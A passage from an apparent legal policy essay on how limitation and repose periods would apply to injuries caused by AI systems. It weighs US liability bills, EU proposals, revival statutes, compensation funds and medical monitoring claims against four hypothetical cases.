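Most of the later American proposals are about who should be liable. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability when AI agents hack into computers (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's call for new regulation sets him against much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

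In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a move towards product liability.

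If Congress creates a new federal claim without setting a deadline, a general statute from 1990 gives victims four years from accrual to sue. They would not face a repose period, but the statute does not say that time starts at discovery. Judges are reluctant to add a discovery rule themselves after *TRW* and *Rotkiske*, the cases about the stolen identity and the misdelivered court papers. An applicant like the one in Case C might lose his claim in 2031, three years before the audit. A drafter who wants to help victims of hidden harm therefore has to write the discovery rule into the bill, as Durbin and Hawley did.

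Two other bills would not change the time limits for injured people. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, relies on civil penalties and court orders against developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The RISE Act would give developers immunity for errors an AI product makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. The bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, makes exceptions for recklessness and for developers that fail to publish and update certain information. If a radiotherapy doctor counts as a learned professional, the patient in Case B might have no claim against the developer, no matter how soon he sued.

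The White House prefers existing law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that current liability rules would work better than new ones. For injuries that appear years later, existing law includes Tennessee's ten-year limit.

A reform that sets no time limits can still shorten the time people have to sue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) for states to adopt. The act has no time limits of its own, but it would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products "for all purposes" of a state's product liability law. In Tennessee, that law includes a repose period, so the woman in Case A could no longer avoid it by arguing that her chatbot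 was a service.

Her best answer would be to cite another clause, under which the model law does not limit negligence or other existing claims. A court might read that clause as preserving whatever time she had before. But a legislature that adopted the model law could avoid the dispute by exempting AI models from its repose statute.

The model law also requires developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years after release, and lets a court draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce them. For a chatbot released in January 2027, the duty could end in January 2033, seven years before the diagnosis in Case A. The law would not cover Cases B and C, because it excludes models built for a single task.

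### The European proposals

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed much longer limits for AI harms. Its resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and would have given people 30 years from the date of the harm to sue over injury or death. For property damage and certain financial losses, the limit would have been ten years from the loss or 30 years from the system's operation, whichever ended first.

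Counting from the harm would have solved the problem in Case D. If the control code counted as high-risk, a worker injured in 2039 would have had until 2069 to claim. In Case C, the audit came out in 2034, and the applicant would have had until 2037 to claim if his loss qualified. Parliament paired these generous limits with caps on compensation of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. The caps would have given insurers a maximum to plan for, even if claims arrived late.

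The European Commission did not adopt this plan. In 2022 it instead proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove but left limitation periods to national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. That same year, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee revived the idea of strict liability for high-risk AI. If the EU returns to the subject, Parliament's 2020 text is a better starting point on time limits than the Commission's.

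### A federal start date for pollution claims

Congress can help late claimants without creating a new federal claim, as it did with the hazardous-waste rule at issue in *Waldburger*. That rule moves the start of a state's limitation period but does not change its length. The rule, set out in GovInfo's *Actions under State law for damages from exposure to hazardous substances*, covers personal injury and property damage from pollutants that a facility releases into the environment.

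Suppose a state allows two years from exposure, and a woman who drank polluted water in 2010 learns in 2020 that it made her ill. The federal rule starts the two years in 2020, so she has until 2022 to sue. PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare* explains that for a child, the time starts at discovery or, if later, when the child reaches adulthood or gets a legal representative.

The rule has given many people more time to sue in states with old-fashioned starting dates. After the owners in Asheville lost, members of Congress proposed a bill, summarised by Legilist, to extend the rule to repose periods, but Congress did not pass it.

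Software is not a pollutant, so the present rule would not help in any of the four cases. A version for AI could help the woman in Case A in New York, where a court might otherwise start the time limit from her use of the chatbot in 2027. It could also help the patient in Case B in a state that starts the limit from the overdose. It would not help either of them in Tennessee, or the worker in Case D, who knows of his injury at once. The applicant in Case C would benefit only if he had a claim under state law.

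### Reopening expired claims

A revival statute can help people whose time has already run out, including those whom a repose period excluded. When New York adopted its discovery rule for toxic substances in 1986, it also gave people harmed by DES, asbestos, tungsten carbide, the pesticide chlordane or the plastic polyvinyl chloride one year to bring claims that had expired under the old exposure rule. The state's highest court upheld the law in *Hymowitz*, the DES case about market shares. In 2017 the court said a revival statute is valid if it is a reasonable response to an injustice.

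The federal constitution generally allows a state to reopen expired claims, but some state constitutions do not. In 2020, Utah's highest court struck down a law that revived expired claims by victims of child sexual abuse. Tennessee has one of the strictest repose periods, and its legislature would find it hard to make an exception after a claim has expired because the state's courts also treat an expired time limit as a right of the defendant.

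Revival also depends on politics. DES daughters were numerous and could organise, and New York's legislature knew which products to put on its list. If an investigation in 2045 found that one planning model had caused overdoses in hundreds of patients, those patients might persuade a legislature to act. Former users of a companion chatbot might too, once scientists agreed on the harm. A single worker hurt by one factory's code or a man refused a loan probably would not.

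Britain went further after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people and led inspectors to find dangerous defects in many other buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022 extended the time limit for claims over homes in England and Wales that are unfit to live in. The limit was six years from completion, and is now 30 years for homes completed before 28 June 2022 and 15 years for later ones. For example, a claim over flats finished in 2000 had expired in 2006, but the Act reopened it until 2030.

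The Act does not reopen claims that the parties had settled or a court had decided, and a judge must dismiss a revived claim if it would breach the defendant's human rights. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court let a housebuilder rely on the longer period in a dispute with the engineers who had designed some of its blocks. So the change has helped residents and also companies seeking to recover costs from each other.

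The Act's approach would suit the worker in Case D because it applies whether the defect was dormant or the injury latent. A 15-year limit from installation would give him until January 2042. It would also cover the woman in Case A, who becomes ill in 2040, but the patient in Case B would miss it by about a year. A 30-year limit would cover all three. One weakness of the comparison is that few people expect a chatbot to last for generations, as they do a block of flats.

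### Funds with their own deadlines

A compensation fund pays injured people without asking them to prove fault, and it can outlast the firm that hurt them. The American vaccine injury programme, funded by a tax on each dose, began in 1988 and had paid more than $5 billion by 2025. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear, and a person whose case matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine was the cause.

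The US vaccine injury compensation programme has a harsher deadline than most discovery rules. Claimants must file within three years of the first symptom, even if no one knew what it meant. Melissa Cloer, a doctor, had her first symptom of multiple sclerosis in 1997, after a hepatitis B vaccination. She was diagnosed in 2003, learned of a possible link to the vaccine in 2004 and filed a claim in 2005. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that her deadline had passed in 2000.

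The programme is more generous when new science leads the government to add an injury to the table. People who suffered that injury in the previous eight years then get two years to claim. If a fund for chatbot injuries copied both rules, and the woman in Case A had her first symptom in 2040, her ordinary deadline would be 2043. If the fund added her illness to its table in 2046, she could still claim until 2048. But if she had been anxious at 15 and the fund treated that as the first symptom, she could not claim under either rule.

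In much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear reactor must pay for an accident regardless of fault, and must hold insurance or other funds to do so. Victims used to have ten years from the accident to claim. In 2004, countries agreed a revised treaty that gives them 30 years for death and personal injury but still ten for other losses. It came into force only in 2022, partly because insurers were slow to cover the additional years, and no major accident has yet tested it.

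Both nuclear periods start at the accident, so the age of the reactor makes no difference. A similar rule for AI would help the worker in Case D as much as Parliament's 2020 plan would have. He may not need such a rule to recover his basic losses, because most industrial countries already have no-fault insurance for injuries at work. In the United States, workers' compensation would normally pay his medical bills and part of his wages, and the deadline for claiming it runs from the accident. It does not cover pain and suffering, so he could recover damages for that only by suing someone other than his employer, such as the developer.

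New Zealand has the most flexible deadline. Its public accident scheme covers injuries from medical treatment as well as accidents, and in return people give up most rights to sue for them. Claims are due within a year, but the scheme may reject a claim for being late only if the delay makes it harder to decide. This addresses stale evidence directly, without assuming that all old evidence is bad. The patient in Case B could probably claim there in 2043 if the hospital had kept his dose records. The woman in Case A probably could not, because the scheme covers mental injury only in limited circumstances, such as when it follows a physical injury.

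A fund for AI injuries would find it harder to decide which injuries to list in its table than to set a deadline. Doctors could list cancers that follow a recorded radiation overdose, but they have no basis yet for listing a psychiatric illness that follows childhood use of a chatbot. None of these schemes would cover the applicant in Case C, since they deal mainly with injuries to people.

### Claims before anyone is ill

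Some courts avoid the problem of late illness by letting people sue while they are still well. In a medical monitoring claim, the defendant pays for regular tests because it has raised the claimant's risk of disease. New Jersey's highest court upheld about $8.2 million for this purpose in 1987, after a town's landfill polluted residents' wells. It also said that residents who later fell ill could sue again over the illness.

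Other courts have refused to award the cost of medical monitoring. In 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a lump sum for a railway worker exposed to asbestos, fearing that too many people with slight exposures would sue. In 2013, New York's highest court turned down healthy longtime smokers who wanted lung scans, worried that such claims would use up money that sick people would need. But Vermont's legislature created a monitoring claim in 2022 for people exposed to toxic substances.

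Courts that accept these claims usually require a significant exposure to a proven hazard and a test that can detect the illness early enough to help. The patient in Case B could meet those conditions if he learned of the overdose in 2030. Regular screening might find his cancer earlier, and he would be well within any ten-year limit. The woman in Case A could not, because nobody has shown that childhood chatbot use carries such a risk and no test would reveal the illness in advance. In Case D, it makes more sense to test the code than the worker.

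A monitoring award pays for tests but does not extend a repose period. If the patient's cancer appeared in 2043, Tennessee's ten-year limit would still end his product claim, however long he had been monitored.

English courts can avoid that result for a claimant who is already injured by awarding provisional damages. These compensate him now on the assumption that he will not develop a named serious disease, and let him return for more if he does. Suppose the overdose in Case B burned the patient's skin in 2028 and he sued in 2030. The court could name a second cancer in its order and allow him to return at any time in his life. When the tumour appeared in 2043, he would be continuing a case he had started in time, so the ten-year long-stop should not apply. If the overdose had caused no injury by 2030, he could not have sued then, because the House of Lords decided in 2007 that a risk of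 future disease is not enough by itself to support a claim.
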